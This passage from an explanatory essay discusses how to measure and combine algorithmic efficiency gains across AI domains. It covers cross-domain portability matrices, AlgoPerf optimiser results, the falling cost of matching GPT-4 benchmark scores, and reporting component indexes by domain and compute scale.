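in the second domain. A separate value of m for each pair of domains gives a matrix. The values below are invented and only illustrate the method.

| Gain found in | Share in vision | Share in language | Share in games | Share in robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Language | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Games | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If robotics had no methods of its own and borrowed from all three, its gain would be

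25^0.4 × 60^0.3 × 8^0.1 ≈ 15

Multiplying gains from different domains makes sense when a field such as robotics borrows methods from each of them, because the methods all reduce the compute needed for the same task. This assumes that the methods are different. If vision and language both improved by adopting the Transformer, robotics could adopt it only once, and multiplying the two gains would count it twice.

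The measured gains in the other domains need similar care because they already include gains from borrowed methods, and adding those again would count them twice. A portability of 0.5 from language to vision makes language's 60x gain worth 7.7x in vision. If that 7.7x is part of vision's measured 25x, the remaining 3.2x came from vision's own research and anything it borrowed from games.

Nobody has measured any of the entries outside the diagonal for a whole field. Epoch AI's domain transfer multiplier is an entry of this kind, from vision to transformative AI, but its median of 0.66 comes from a poll. The closest measurements come from AlgoPerf and concern single optimisers. Schedule-Free AdamW brought a gain of 2.6x in translation and 1.6x in one image task, which implies a portability of

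ln 1.6 / ln 2.6 ≈ 0.5

It slowed training in one of the speech tasks, for a portability of about −0.2. Distributed Shampoo's portability from the same image task was only about 0.1 to translation, but 1.1 to predicting molecular properties. Matrix entries can therefore be negative or greater than 1, and they vary with the method. The tests of language-model components on proteins and of a shogi network on chess do not provide the pair of compute gains that an entry requires.

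### One general model, several gains

General-purpose models might seem to avoid the problem of dividing compute into shares, because a single training run, with one compute total, can produce a model that describes photographs, writes text and plays games.

The shares disappear, but the gains still differ. If a new general model takes 10^25 FLOP to train, the old method might need 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match it in vision, 6 × 10^26 in language and 8 × 10^25 in games. The gains are again 25x, 60x and 8x. The new model's compute is the same for all three, but each gain also depends on the old method's scaling curve for that task.

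Matching the new model at everything would take a single old-style run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP, a gain of 60x, and the resulting model would be better than the new one in vision and games. If the gains are the same at smaller scales, the new method needs only an eighth of the compute to match an old model trained with 10^25 FLOP at everything, because games improved least. The total gain is therefore 60x or 8x, depending on which model is being matched, and the averages of 31x, 41x and 48x do not describe either comparison.

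The prices of general models also show how much progress can vary by task. Epoch AI lists GPT-4's March 2023 price as $37.50 per million tokens. By the end of July 2024, people could match its original scores for much less.

| Test | Lowest price for GPT-4's original score | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programming exercises | $0.10 | 375x |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | $0.13 | 290x |
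| MMLU, general knowledge | $2.19 | 17x |

The cheapest model to match GPT-4 in programming was the smallest version of Llama 3.1. It scored 71 percent on MMLU, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4, so it could not replace GPT-4 on every task.

Progress differs even within one test. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) grouped models by their score on GPQA Diamond and tracked the cost of running the test. The cost fell by 31x a year in the highest-scoring group but only 1.7x in the lowest. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition from the overall trend, they attributed about 3x a year to better algorithms. These figures measure the cost of using models, and the corresponding gains in training compute could differ by more or by less.

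Estimating a single capability score from many benchmarks avoids having to choose one task, but the score still gives some tasks more weight than others.

### Reporting the gains without a total

Researchers could instead publish a separate gain for each domain at each scale of compute, without combining them into a total. A developer of small speech models could then use the figure for speech at small scale, and someone forecasting the largest training runs could use figures for the largest scale.

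Whether algorithms or hardware contributed more to efficiency can depend on the scale of compute, and a total that mixes scales would hide this. Gundlach and colleagues, in their experiments on LSTMs and Transformers, note that Moore's law would make hardware about 32 times as efficient over ten years. They suggest that algorithms might have contributed only about 20x at 10^16 FLOP, but their estimate for about 10^22 FLOP, which was typical of 2023, is in the thousands.

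Smith expected people to keep comparing performance by a single number, so he wanted that number to be the best available. He noted that many people think performance has too many dimensions for this. A law or safety policy with a threshold also needs a definite quantity, even if it sets a separate threshold for each domain.

Consumer price indexes offer a workable compromise. Agencies first calculate indexes for categories such as food, clothing and transport, then combine them into a total. If AI researchers published similar component indexes, along with the reference method and weights, readers could substitute their own weights. But most of these component indexes do not exist yet. Even for language models, the data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were too sparse to separate the gains by scale.
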